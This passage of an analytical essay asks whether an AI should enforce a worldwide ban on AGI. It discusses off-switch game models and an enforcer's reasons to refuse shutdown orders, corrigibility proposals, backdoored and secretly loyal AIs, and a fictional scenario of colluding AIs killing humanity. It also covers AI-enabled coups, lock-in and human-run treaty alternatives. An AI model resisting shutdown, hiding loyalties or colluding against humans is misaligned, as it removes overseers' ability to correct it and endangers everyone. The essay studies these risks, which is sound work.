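| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | about 1.2% |
| 99.9% | 9.978 | 9.99 | about 0.12% |

If the AI is 99 per cent confident, an official who is wrong once in fifty cases is already too unreliable to be worth consulting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the AI is completely certain, waiting is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, since the car already has its destination and the toddler can't judge whether something is wrong.

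When a critic asked how the Nanny would notice someone building a more intelligent machine, Goertzel told the critic to imagine a friendly, intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. He meant the comparison to be reassuring, but few people in that position would let the chimps decide when to dismiss them. A very intelligent enforcer might see its human overseers in much the same way and not let them decide when to shut it down.

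Designers could make the AI less certain, but in the model, a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly concludes that a robot with too much uncertainty has a strong incentive to wait but is too inefficient to be useful. An enforcing AI that waited for permission before every action would make accusations and leave the enforcement to people.

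Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about *U*. If there were other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide. An enforcer with worldwide surveillance would have many other sources.

### When a shutdown order looks like an attack

An AI empowered to stop AGI projects has reason to be suspicious of an order to shut down. Anyone who wants to build an AGI has to disable it first, so it should expect such orders from the people it is supposed to stop. An AI that schedules hospital operations has little reason for the same suspicion, because hardly anybody gains by turning it off for a bad reason.

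Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the proper authorities decide the enforcer has gone wrong and order it to shut down, and a 4 per cent chance that would-be AGI builders get a shutdown order sent by forging one or by bribing or threatening an official. An order that arrives is then four times as likely to be an attack as a genuine correction. The enforcer's designers could raise the probability that an order is genuine from 20 to 80 per cent by making the channel secure enough to cut the attackers' yearly chance of success to 0.25 per cent.

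Even that might not be enough to make the AI obey. Suppose it estimates that obeying an attacker would do 100 units of harm, because someone would then build a dangerous AGI, and that refusing a genuine order would do 10. If there is a 20% chance that the order comes from an attacker, the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20 from obeying and 0.8 × 10 = 8 from refusing. The important figure is the 10, which is the AI's own estimate of how much harm it would do by continuing to run when the authorities think it shouldn't. An AI that is confident in its goals will make that estimate low. As its judgement gets worse without its noticing, it will give less weight to the people trying to tell it so.

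Perfect authentication would prove who sent a shutdown order but not why. A president might send a properly signed order because her own country's laboratories are ready to build an AGI and the enforcer would stop them. Judged only by the original goal of preventing AGI, a lawful decision to allow it is as bad as a theft of the shutdown codes. Rules about who may order a shutdown would help only if the AI followed them even when it disagreed with the result.

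The designers can't remove all resistance to shutdown, because an enforcer that shuts down for anyone who asks would be useless. They have to build in some resistance and hope that it applies only to people who shouldn't be able to shut it down. This is unusual for safety engineers, since any resistance to shutdown is a fault in most AI systems.

Software updates raise the same problem. One commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the post in which Critch proposed his "AI immune system", suggested that any system able to detect rogue AI would have to be complex, take in data from unsafe machines and receive frequent updates, so a superhuman hacker could probably break into it. Another had argued that engineers can already build systems that are extremely hard to hack, by using code that nobody can modify, several computers that check one another and very limited connections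 to the outside. An enforcer built this way would be harder for AGI builders to hack, but its makers couldn't correct it either.

### Designs that accept correction

Some researchers have tried to design AI systems that would not resist shutdown. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) considered an AI with a shutdown button. They wanted it to shut down safely when someone pressed the button, but to have no reason to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted it to pass this behaviour on to any subsystems it created and to keep it when it modified itself. They found that no proposal had yet met all of these requirements and described the problem as "wide-open".

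One of the early proposals was utility indifference, which gives the AI a bonus when someone presses its shutdown button. If the AI expects 100 units of value from continuing and 30 from shutting down, the bonus is 70. The AI then gains nothing by blocking the button, but it also has no incentive to protect the button, keep it working or check that a shutdown order is valid. An indifferent enforcer would therefore let a rogue laboratory switch it off as readily as it would let its makers.

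The philosopher Elliott Thornley has built on this work with theorems about when an agent will interfere with its shutdown button. They suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent the button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when this means giving up something they value. One condition is that the agent can rank any two outcomes or regard them as exactly equal. Thornley has proposed training AI systems that don't fully meet this condition. Such an AI would prefer a better result to a worse one if shutdown came at the same time in both, but it would have no preference between outcomes in which shutdown came at different times. This differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent between two dates would accept a penny to switch from one to the other, while someone with no preference need not. The AI is therefore less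 likely to move the date for a small advantage.

This would remove much of the enforcer's motive for resisting shutdown, even by the people it polices, so human guards would have to protect it from them. That may be a reasonable division of labour, since guarding a few buildings is easier than policing every computer in the world. The harder part is getting a large neural network to have the intended preferences and keep them in situations its training didn't cover. A theorem about agents with clearly defined preferences can't establish that a particular network has such preferences.

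A more radical idea is to give the AI the goal of being shut down. Goldstein (2024) argues in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that this would provide a useful tripwire, because an AI that worked out how to escape human control would shut itself down and harm nobody. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an AI would have a reason to manipulate people into turning it off, but Goldstein doesn't think this is a very serious problem. It looks more serious when the AI controls robots and cyber weapons, because frightening people could be a quick way to get them to turn it off. The tripwire also gives AGI builders an easy way to disable the AI, since they only need to help it reach its off switch.

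These proposals make it harder to claim that every advanced AI must resist shutdown. But they leave open how an enforcing AI could accept correction without also giving in to attack, and they often rely on someone else to tell the two apart.

### Whether a weak enforcer could do the job

If no design guarantees that a powerful AI will accept shutdown, its makers might prefer one that is too weak to resist. In a passage that Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky explains why nobody has found a "pivotal weak act" for such an AI to perform. The act would have to use an AI too weak to be dangerous, stop every other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and be something that people can't already do without the AI. Yudkowsky believes no such act exists, because stopping everyone takes a great deal of power and "nothing which can do that is passively safe in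 virtue of its weakness".

He contrasts burning all GPUs with sending GPT-4 onto Twitter to make scientifically literate arguments about everything. Sending GPT-4 onto Twitter might be nice, but it wouldn't prevent a company like Facebook from destroying the world six months later. Burning the GPUs would prevent that, but people would be relying on a system that can solve problems they can't. Critch accepts that no weak act would be enough, which is largely why he doesn't want one group to act alone.

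The AI doesn't have to hold all the power, however. Weak programs could read chip monitors and analyse electricity use while states sent in the police. Yudkowsky's conditions exclude most such plans, because people could in principle start now on a plan that relies on the police. He may well be right that they won't do it in time, but that is a prediction about politics and is little evidence about which AI systems are safe.

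His claim is much more convincing for an AI that does the enforcing itself. Such an AI has to break into data centres that governments are defending, which takes much the same skill as breaking into the computers that control its own off switch. It also has to find projects whose members are hiding from it, and it could look for officials secretly planning to disable it in a similar way. Its makers might gain some advantage by building a cut-off into the hardware, but the cut-off would have to work against a machine they had built to defeat other people's security.

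### Consensus-1

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, includes a peace treaty centred on an AI. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each depend on a misaligned AI. The two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans, and they persuade both militaries to build enormous arsenals. In 2029 they propose a settlement in which a new AI, Consensus-1, which they design together, will replace them both. Its official purpose is to help both countries and everyone else flourish. International monitors watch the Americans replace all the chips running their AI, and the Chinese follow a similar procedure. The monitors can confirm the replacement, but the new AI's real goals are a compromise between the distorted goals of the old ones.

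Consensus-1 then extends its control mostly by getting permission. Its robot economy fills the special economic zones set aside for it and needs more land, and by then it has captured the governments and media that might have refused. Diseases disappear and poverty ends, and people trust it more with every week without signs of treachery. In mid-2030 it kills most of humanity with biological weapons. It never has to refuse a shutdown order, because the people who could give one see no reason to until it is too late.

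The story illustrates how a treaty AI could fail, but it is fiction, so it is not evidence that a real one would. Because Consensus-1 has hidden goals from the start, the story also leaves out the possibility that an enforcing AI could gradually widen its mandate while openly pursuing the goal its makers gave it.

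## The case that it would entrench whoever configured it

Suppose an enforcing AI interprets its mandate as its makers meant it, accepts corrections, and shuts down when the right person tells it to. Nobody would need to fear an AI takeover, but most people could still be worse off than with a less reliable machine. The people who configured the AI would lose out if it disobeyed them, so they would have every reason to help stop it. But if it obeys them perfectly, they gain the most from keeping it running, even though they are the people best placed to shut it down.

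Even dictators rely on other people, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), because military force takes soldiers and government takes civil servants. Those people can refuse orders, leak information, work slowly or change sides, whereas a perfectly obedient AI would do none of these things.

### How a regime could last

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The institution would have to store its goals without loss, have AIs carry them out faithfully, and keep everyone else from interfering.

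A written constitution preserves its founders' words, but later generations can learn little from it about how the founders would have judged a case they never imagined. An institution with AGI could instead store minds, which might be human brains copied onto computers or AIs that had spent a long time going over difficult cases with the founders. Whenever a new question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy and ask it. To correct errors in the stored data, it could compare several copies and use the majority value for each digit. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the majority will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, that falls to about 0.001 per cent. If the copies were kept on different continents, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

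Finnveden and colleagues say the goals an institution could preserve in this way include enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction and always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. An enforcing AI's makers would presumably intend something like the weapons ban, but the same technology would work just as well for carrying out the wishes of a ruling family.

Storing the goals doesn't guarantee that the AIs will keep following them. An AI has to keep learning about the world, and what it learns might change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could often reset its AIs to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put important decisions to a vote of many copies. Voting removes random errors but not a flaw that all the copies share. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution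 could prevent them from hearing it, or even halt philosophy and technological progress.

For the last step, Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that has uncontested military and economic dominance, at least for a time, and wants to keep it. It could then make enough loyal AIs to outnumber everyone else and watch anyone who might threaten it.

They think the claims about storage and about suppressing challengers are solid, and are somewhat less certain about the loyalty of the AIs. They know of no credible objection to total stability but can't exclude every source of drift. They are especially confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing. They think there is at least a 20 per cent chance that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that this is more likely than not if alien civilisations don't interfere.

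These are claims about what is feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues say much less about what is likely. They allow that almost nobody may want to build an institution that its own founders couldn't later change. They also don't claim that such stability would be possible as soon as somebody builds AGI. But they don't think it would necessarily take much effort. If people stopped dying of old age, no major inventions remained, and anyone could cheaply build an AI loyal to any goal, the world's values might settle without anyone planning it.

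An enforcing AI would be a disaster even if it kept someone in power for only two generations. Much less of the argument has to be right for that to happen than for it to keep them in power for a million years.

### What has ended regimes before

No government has lasted anything like a million years, which seems to be evidence against the argument. Finnveden and colleagues reply by examining four causes of past instability: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. By stopping AGI projects, the AI would suppress much of the technological change, and whoever configured it could use it to weaken the other three causes.

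New technologies have often shifted power towards people with different values. Farming brought larger groups together and favoured hierarchies, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. AGI could cause a larger shift than either, but the enforcing AI would be there to stop any challenger from building it.

Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. An AI that policed only AGI would leave foreign armies alone, and a coalition might still defeat the state that controlled it. But an AI able to break into any data centre could probably break into military computers too, if the people who configured it asked.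 Other countries could still weaken the regime by example for as long as they were free to do better.

Death is harder for configurers to escape. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten, and Egyptians gradually returned to the old religion after he died. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. An enforcing AI can outlive its configurers, so the effect of their deaths depends on whom it obeys afterwards. If it obeys whoever holds a certain office, each new holder may change its direction, but if it has to do what its configurers would have wanted, it will carry on as before when they die.

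Many coups have succeeded because soldiers or security forces joined them or stood aside. An obedient AI in their place would do neither, and the surveillance it used to find secret laboratories would also detect people planning a coup. Rebels would have to defeat the AI, which would be very difficult if it was strong enough to shut down any laboratory on Earth.

### Where the dominance would come from

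The argument starts with an institution that already dominates the world, and an enforcing AI would create much of this dominance through its ordinary work. That partly answers a sceptic who objects that no government is in that position today.

Finnveden and colleagues observe that a loyal AI might not be able to monitor a much more capable one, because it wouldn't understand what the other was doing. A dominant institution might therefore have to prohibit every AI more capable than its own. If a government announced such a prohibition to protect its own power, other governments would resist fiercely. But an AI empowered to stop AGI projects would have the prohibition as its official purpose, and those governments might have consented to it.

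The ban would also make it easier to engineer loyal AIs. Developers in a race have to use AIs that can compete, even if they don't understand them well, whereas an institution that has outlawed its competitors can use slower AIs and take years to check them. Whoever configures the AI also doesn't have to aim for permanence at the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant group might first secure a few decades of stability and extend them later. They count central enforcement of international agreements among the things that take a lot of effort to set up, after which further stability might take little. Governments that build an enforcing AI to last fifty years will have made much of that initial effort already.

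Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm other militaries and stop rivals by sabotage, persuasion or force. By default, the project's governing board would have the final say over the AI's behaviour. In a private company, the chief executive might take over that power by outwitting or ignoring the board, although the company's home government would probably step in first. The note tentatively recommends control by a coalition of democratic countries under an interim agreement.

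The configurers' dominance would depend heavily on whether the ban applied to them. If the enforcing AI were made of narrow programs and nobody had AGI, farms, power stations and armies would still depend on human workers, who could go on strike. The institution Finnveden and colleagues describe is safe from strikes because AIs do all its essential work. They think AI well short of human ability in some areas might be enough to run such an institution, but a ban without exceptions would still make their scenario harder to reach. An exemption for the configurers' own AGI, perhaps on the grounds that the enforcer needs it, would remove this obstacle and leave everyone else under the ban.

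### What the watching would cost

Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning one loyal AI to watch each person at all times, though they think this is far more than stability would require. In 2022, renting eight A100s, a common AI chip, cost about $10 an hour, and together they probably provided at least as much computing power as a human brain. At that price, running one watcher around the clock would cost $87,600 a year. Watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world economic output at the time.

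Prices since then have moved in different directions. GPUPriceBook, a price-comparison site, listed A100s from about $0.74 an hour each in June 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60 in November 2026 for a group of chips from 2020 to 2023 that includes the A100 and the faster H100. Amazon charges $47.757 an hour for eight H100s, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

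The table applies these prices to eight chips per watcher. The last column assumes that the enforcer watches only 1,000 large computing sites, with 100 watchers at each. Both numbers are illustrative.

| Price used | One watcher for a year | 8 billion people | 1,000 computing sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 an hour, 2022 (Finnveden and colleagues) | $87,600 | $701 trillion | $8.8 billion |
| $5.92 an hour, cheapest A100s (GPUPriceBook) | $51,900 | $415 trillion | $5.2 billion |
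| $12.80 an hour, median for 2020–2023 chips (Sarı) | $112,100 | $897 trillion | $11.2 billion |
| $47.76 an hour, Amazon's H100s (IntuitionLabs) | $418,400 | $3,347 trillion | $41.8 billion |

The Amazon figure exaggerates the increase, since eight H100s do much more work than eight A100s, but watching everyone is still far too expensive. Finnveden and colleagues noted that the price of computing had historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At the slowest of those rates, the 2022 price would have halved in four years, and only the cheapest listing comes close to that. A shortage may partly explain why the others don't. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes customers competing to pay $14 an hour for a single newer chip.

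At the cheapest 2026 price, computing would have to become about 370 times cheaper for a constant human-level watcher to cost $140 per person per year, the same as Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. That would take about 10 years at the fastest historical rate and 33 at the slowest. It could take longer because chips are approaching physical limits, but AGI could speed up progress and make the world much richer. The configurers could save money sooner by having simple software do most of the watching. If the software called in the human-level watcher only 1 per cent of the time, the cost at the two lower 2026 prices would be about $4 trillion to $9 trillion a year, plus the cost of the software. That is still enormous but, unlike the cost of constant human-level watching at those prices, it is less than the world produces in a year.

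Watching the large sites would cost a few billion to a few tens of billions of dollars a year, which one rich state could afford alone. As long as AGI required such sites, watching them would be enough to keep rivals from building it. Whoever configured the AI could therefore gain their advantage long before they could afford to watch everyone, and pay for wider surveillance later.

### Hidden and exclusive loyalties

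Davidson and colleagues identify three ways advanced AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AIs loyal only to them, somebody could build AIs with secret loyalties, or a few people could gain exclusive access to abilities useful for seizing power. They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to stage such a coup, even in established democracies. The people who configure an enforcing AI would probably come from the same groups.

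A successful enforcing AI gives whoever configured it exclusive access, since it prevents everyone else from having AGI. That makes some of the usual remedies hard to apply. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies share their most advanced systems with multiple stakeholders and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. An enforcing AI could use monitoring software from different suppliers, but the ban might cover an independent AI strong enough to restrain it.

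A secret loyalty could let one person control the enforcer even if its official mandate was fair. Goertzel thought fear might deter the Nanny's developers from adding a hidden override, because some people who suspected one would probably capture the developers and torture them for the password. But the developers would face the same suspicion, and so the same danger, if they left the override out and couldn't prove it. If they did include one, they could use the Nanny to protect themselves as soon as it was running. Goertzel's suggestion of open and international development is better, because outsiders could look for an override before the launch.

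Inspectors might not find a backdoor, which is a hidden way to control an AI. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) mention the possibility that somebody inserts one during training without the AI being aware of it. Asking such an AI about its loyalties wouldn't help inspectors, because it would answer honestly without knowing about the backdoor.

An AI may favour the people in charge of it without anyone plotting to make it do so. In an experiment reported in *Loyalty Capture* (2026), eight leading AI models recommended investments for a fictional company across 5,757 trials. The results suggest that the models favoured the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, although nobody had told them to. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) finds that some AI systems selectively play down controversies about their own creators. Slanted advice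 is much less serious than a coup, but an enforcing AI with a similar bias might be slower to suspect its maker's laboratory than a competitor's, even without instructions to favour its maker.

### Obedience to whom

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that, other things being equal, making an AGI more obedient lowers the risk that it takes power for itself but raises the risk that people use it to take power. If an AGI pursues one group's aims, that group can use it against everyone else. A disobedient AGI would be hard to use this way because people couldn't rely on it to carry out a long plan.

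They also distinguish an AI whose goals match a group's wishes today from one whose goals keep matching as those wishes change. An enforcer with fixed goals would be less useful to a later tyrant, but harder to correct.

Which of these designs is safer depends on how long the enforcer operates. Suppose an enforcer with fixed instructions has a 20 per cent chance of having been given disastrously bad ones. Another enforcer always obeys its current controllers, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that control passes to people who will use the enforcer to stay in power permanently. The chance that this has happened after *t* years is 1 − 0.99^*t*. The obedient enforcer is much safer at first, but the risks are equal after about 22 years, and its risk is almost 40 per cent after 50 years. These numbers are invented, and fixed instructions can also go out of date. Still, each change of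 leadership could give control of an obedient enforcer to people who would abuse it, which is one reason some proposals limit how long it may operate.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the tradeoff is avoidable in principle, because an AGI could serve the interests of everyone it might affect, leaving no outside group for it to harm. In practice, the techniques for giving an AI good goals can also give it bad ones, and people with full access to the system can use them to retrain it. Whoever configured the AI would have that access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, but think some influential alignment techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They see more hope in social measures that could reduce both risks, such as slowing the race between developers and requiring outside experts to assess an AI before deployment.

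The two risks can also rise together. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that people attempting a coup with AI would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power instead, because they would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily use other people to control it. If the AI handed them power, that would be evidence that it was obedient, but they would get this evidence only after giving it the chance to keep power for itself. People who configured an enforcing AI and replaced their police and soldiers with it would take the same risk.

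### Binding the configurers

The configurers could promise to use the enforcer only to stop AGI. *Demonstrating Restraint* explains why other countries might doubt a similar promise from the United States. A country that gains overwhelming power may no longer care about the penalties that once made its promises believable. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or existing ones come to enjoy dominance. The configurers would face the same doubts, so their promise would be more convincing if the AI refused to help them break it.

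*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes AI agents that obey their principals (the people or states they work for) except when an order would breach a designated treaty. A treaty might allow an enforcing AI to disable unlicensed AGI projects but forbid it to interfere with elections, courts or the press. Under such a treaty, the AI would refuse a president's order to shut down an opposition newspaper's computers but would still carry out a lawful raid on a data centre. This suits the problem well because it would make the AI less useful for a coup while leaving it able to do its official job.

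The president's lawyers would then claim that the newspaper was hiding an AGI project. Someone has to decide whether the treaty covers the case. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having the AI apply the ordinary international rules for interpreting treaties, and special rules backed by arbitrators or courts. If the AI decides for itself, it may overrule an elected government on what a disputed phrase means. The treaty may not restrain the AI's configurers much if they also appoint the arbitrators.

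A treaty can also protect dictators. The article suggests that future agreements bar AI agents from supporting coups against governments, whether democratically elected or "simply incumbent". Dictators would willingly sign such an agreement. The rule would protect small countries from whoever configured the enforcer, but it could also protect a dictatorship from its own people if the AI treated every popular uprising as a coup.

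Other countries would also have to verify that the AI followed the treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that they would need to know that the AIs they could inspect would refuse forbidden orders, and that there were no powerful AIs they didn't know about. They might have to track computing power to rule out secret data centres. But that search is the enforcing AI's own job, so countries without their own inspectors would be relying on the configurers' AI to tell them whether the configurers were cheating. An inspection would also go out of date quickly, because anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply remove its trained refusals.

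The guarantee also has to outlast the first version of the AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers a chain in which each AI refuses to help build a successor unless the successor carries the same guarantee. If each new generation had a 98 per cent chance of inheriting the guarantee intact, the guarantee would have about a two in three chance of surviving 20 generations. Engineers would therefore want to make the inheritance almost perfect. If they succeeded but had drafted the guarantee badly, people who noticed the mistake fifty years later would find every AI refusing to help fix it.

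A clause that let people amend the rule would recreate the original problem, because whoever controlled the amendments would control the enforcer. The drafters would have to let the public amend the rule while making it very hard for the configurers to do so alone. Constitutions already attempt this, with mixed success, but they rely on judges, soldiers and officials who can refuse unlawful orders. A treaty-following AI might refuse such orders itself, provided the configurers couldn't retrain it.

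### Stability worth having

Finnveden and colleagues think some lasting stability may be desirable. People might want to make basic human rights permanent, and some stability may be necessary to prevent anyone from locking in bad values. If the world had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of falling into a tyranny that nobody could end, the chance within 1,000 years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A society that refused to make anything permanent could therefore come under the permanent rule of the first group willing to entrench itself. On this view, an enforcing AI that stopped would-be tyrants from building AGI would protect people's freedom to change their minds.

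A narrow ban might also fix only one feature of the future. If the AI stopped people from building AGI but had no say over taxes, religion or elections, people could go on arguing about the rest. It might not even have to judge every case correctly. Finnveden and colleagues argue that, in a system for preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction, small differences from its makers' judgement may not matter as long as it stops every flagrant use and rarely interferes with normal life. The comparison is encouraging, but AGI research is much harder to tell apart from ordinary computing than a nuclear attack is from normal life.

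They suggest that a good institution might prevent revolutions and all other change except through a few processes that people had approved in advance, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This is an alternative to entrenchment, and the strongest reason not to treat every durable institution as a tyranny. But building it might require some of the methods a dictator would use, and an enforcing AI would need a reliable way to know that a vote was genuine. If the configurers ran the election and told the AI the result, they could stay in power by reporting a false one, even if the AI enforced every result as instructed.

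Even an honest system might eventually have to give up one of its aims. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution with three aims: to stay in power, to do what the population wants, and not to interfere much with people's beliefs or the technologies that shape them. If new technology leads people to want to replace the institution, it can't satisfy all three. It could step down, ignore them, or start managing what they believe. The makers of an enforcing AI would have to make that choice before switching it on and ensure that nobody could quietly reverse it later.

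## The case for leaving enforcement to human institutions

An enforcing AI is dangerous largely because it replaces people who could disobey, so one response is to keep those people doing the enforcing. Critch holds a version of this view. He agrees that a carelessly built AGI could cause human extinction, and that one will probably appear sooner or later if the world allows it. He also thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escapes onto the internet, but he opposes AGI developers planning to build and use such weapons themselves.

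### The cost of planning an attack

Critch made the argument in two posts in 2022. The first is mostly about the years before any attack, when a laboratory only intends to shut down its rivals by force. Staff change jobs and talk, so the rivals would probably find out. They would fear for their property, and perhaps for their lives if a raid went wrong, which would give them a strong reason to build AGI first and with less care.

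The plan would also damage the laboratory that made it. The laboratory would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions wouldn't want to work with them. As the team grew, its members might start to distrust new colleagues who held ordinary opinions. Critch adds in the second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, that a chief executive would have to wonder whether such an employee might slip out with a thumb drive and turn an AGI against the company. Once the AI worked, the team would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, just when another month of testing would be most valuable.

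Critch's alternative starts before AGI exists. A laboratory will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. To build his "AI immune system", some companies or states might design devices that disable rogue computers, and others might install them in their own jurisdictions. The change would come piecemeal, so no single decision would transform the whole world. Critch claims that this approach is safer and more practical than one laboratory acting alone, but he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

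### Whether the alternative is gentler, or possible

Yudkowsky thought the immune system sounded gentle only because Critch had left it vague. He asked whether the plan included drones to kill political leaders who opposed it, and who would control the drones. Another commenter suspected that a non-nuclear pulse weapon would in practice be a missile with a small explosive charge. If so, a false alarm would mean firing a missile, possibly into China or Russia.

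Yudkowsky is right about the amount of force involved, but it still matters who holds it. If each state controls the devices on its own territory, nobody can turn the whole network against everyone else. However, a state could then spare its own AGI project.

Other critics thought the piecemeal route was hopeless. They pointed out in 2022 that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though regulators had plenty of ideas for a ban and alarming demonstrations. They considered this an easier case than AI, since everyone understands what a plague is and nobody expects to make a fortune from such experiments. One reader answered that governments might react differently to an AI that could overthrow them as well as harm their citizens. Another observed that COVID-19 had put both the American and Chinese governments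 under severe strain.

One of these critics complained that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the problems of getting governments to act together. The critic believed that planning to act alone made success several orders of magnitude more likely, but offered no calculation. This is doubtful, because a team that destroyed the world's AI chips would make an enemy of every government and would have to hold off their armed forces to stop them from rebuilding the factories. An AI that could do that safely might be little easier to build than a fully trustworthy superintelligence.

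### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has produced a much more detailed plan for people to do the enforcing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could go on using existing AI models. The agreement would limit the training of new ones by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility, so training without inspectors present would be limited to roughly what 16 H100s can do.

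| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | More than two years |

The treaty's upper limit on training computation is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training methods and chips, and on kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, developers could match the ability of a model trained at the upper limit while using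 only the computation allowed by the lower limit, where nobody has to approve the training.

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. Inspectors would monitor those sites with cameras and power measurements, and would track new chips from the factory. The two leading powers could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A technical body would coordinate the work, but each power would also gather its own intelligence.

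Governments would enforce the rules at home through their own laws. If a state broke the rules, or stayed outside the coalition and tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. It could then escalate to disrupting the project. Gathering chips in known places would make them easier to destroy if a member kept breaking the rules.

None of this requires giving an AI coercive power. Software could read the instruments, but under the treaty's provisions on training and chips, people decide whether to approve a run, pause it or disable the hardware. Scher and colleagues also doubt that early AGIs could be trusted with important work. Discussing proposals to have such systems solve the alignment problem, they argue that the systems probably wouldn't share their makers' aims, and that people probably couldn't safely get useful work out of them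 if they didn't. An AI that enforced the treaty would have to be trusted even more than one that worked on alignment.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The halt would last until the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for ending it: a years-long record of success in alignment research, broad agreement that its methods work, and a globally monitored project to build the first superintelligence.

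Under the proposed treaty, transfers of chip-making equipment would need the council's consensus, because a country might otherwise join to get the equipment, build up an industry and then withdraw to race ahead. The council could also cap chip production. Countries outside the treaty would find it very hard to buy AI chips.

### Whether people would abuse the same power

The coalition would have many of the powers that make an enforcing AI frightening. It would know where every large cluster is, and it could track the researchers able to build a superintelligence and decide what they may study. Its mandate could also widen. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and it presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build one. Officials could add to the list of dangerous activities over time.

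The vetoes would restrain this, but they could also prolong the ban. If ending it requires consensus, either power could keep it in force after the danger had passed, to keep control of the world's chips. The other could break up the treaty, but smaller countries would have little say.

The strongest protection against misuse of the coalition is that it would depend on human staff. An American president who wanted to use it against a domestic opponent would need inspectors, analysts and police to cooperate, and Chinese inspectors would be watching. Suppose such a plan needs 300 people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of publicly refusing or leaking it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If 300 copies of the same AI did the work, they might all make the same decision, and the chance that any of them refused or leaked the plan could be as low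 as 1 per cent.

Real officials are not independent, though. Their superiors can choose them for loyalty and punish their families, and dictators have usually found enough people to staff a secret police force. Leakers also need protection and somewhere safe to take the information. The draft protects and rewards whistleblowers, which would help expose hidden chips. Staff who reported abuses by the coalition itself would need the same protection and rewards just as much.

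Automation could weaken this check without anyone deciding to create an enforcing AI. The draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. It also considers building controls into chips so that the council could disable the chips remotely. Two governments and a few technicians might then be able to switch off another country's AI, leaving far fewer people in a position to refuse.

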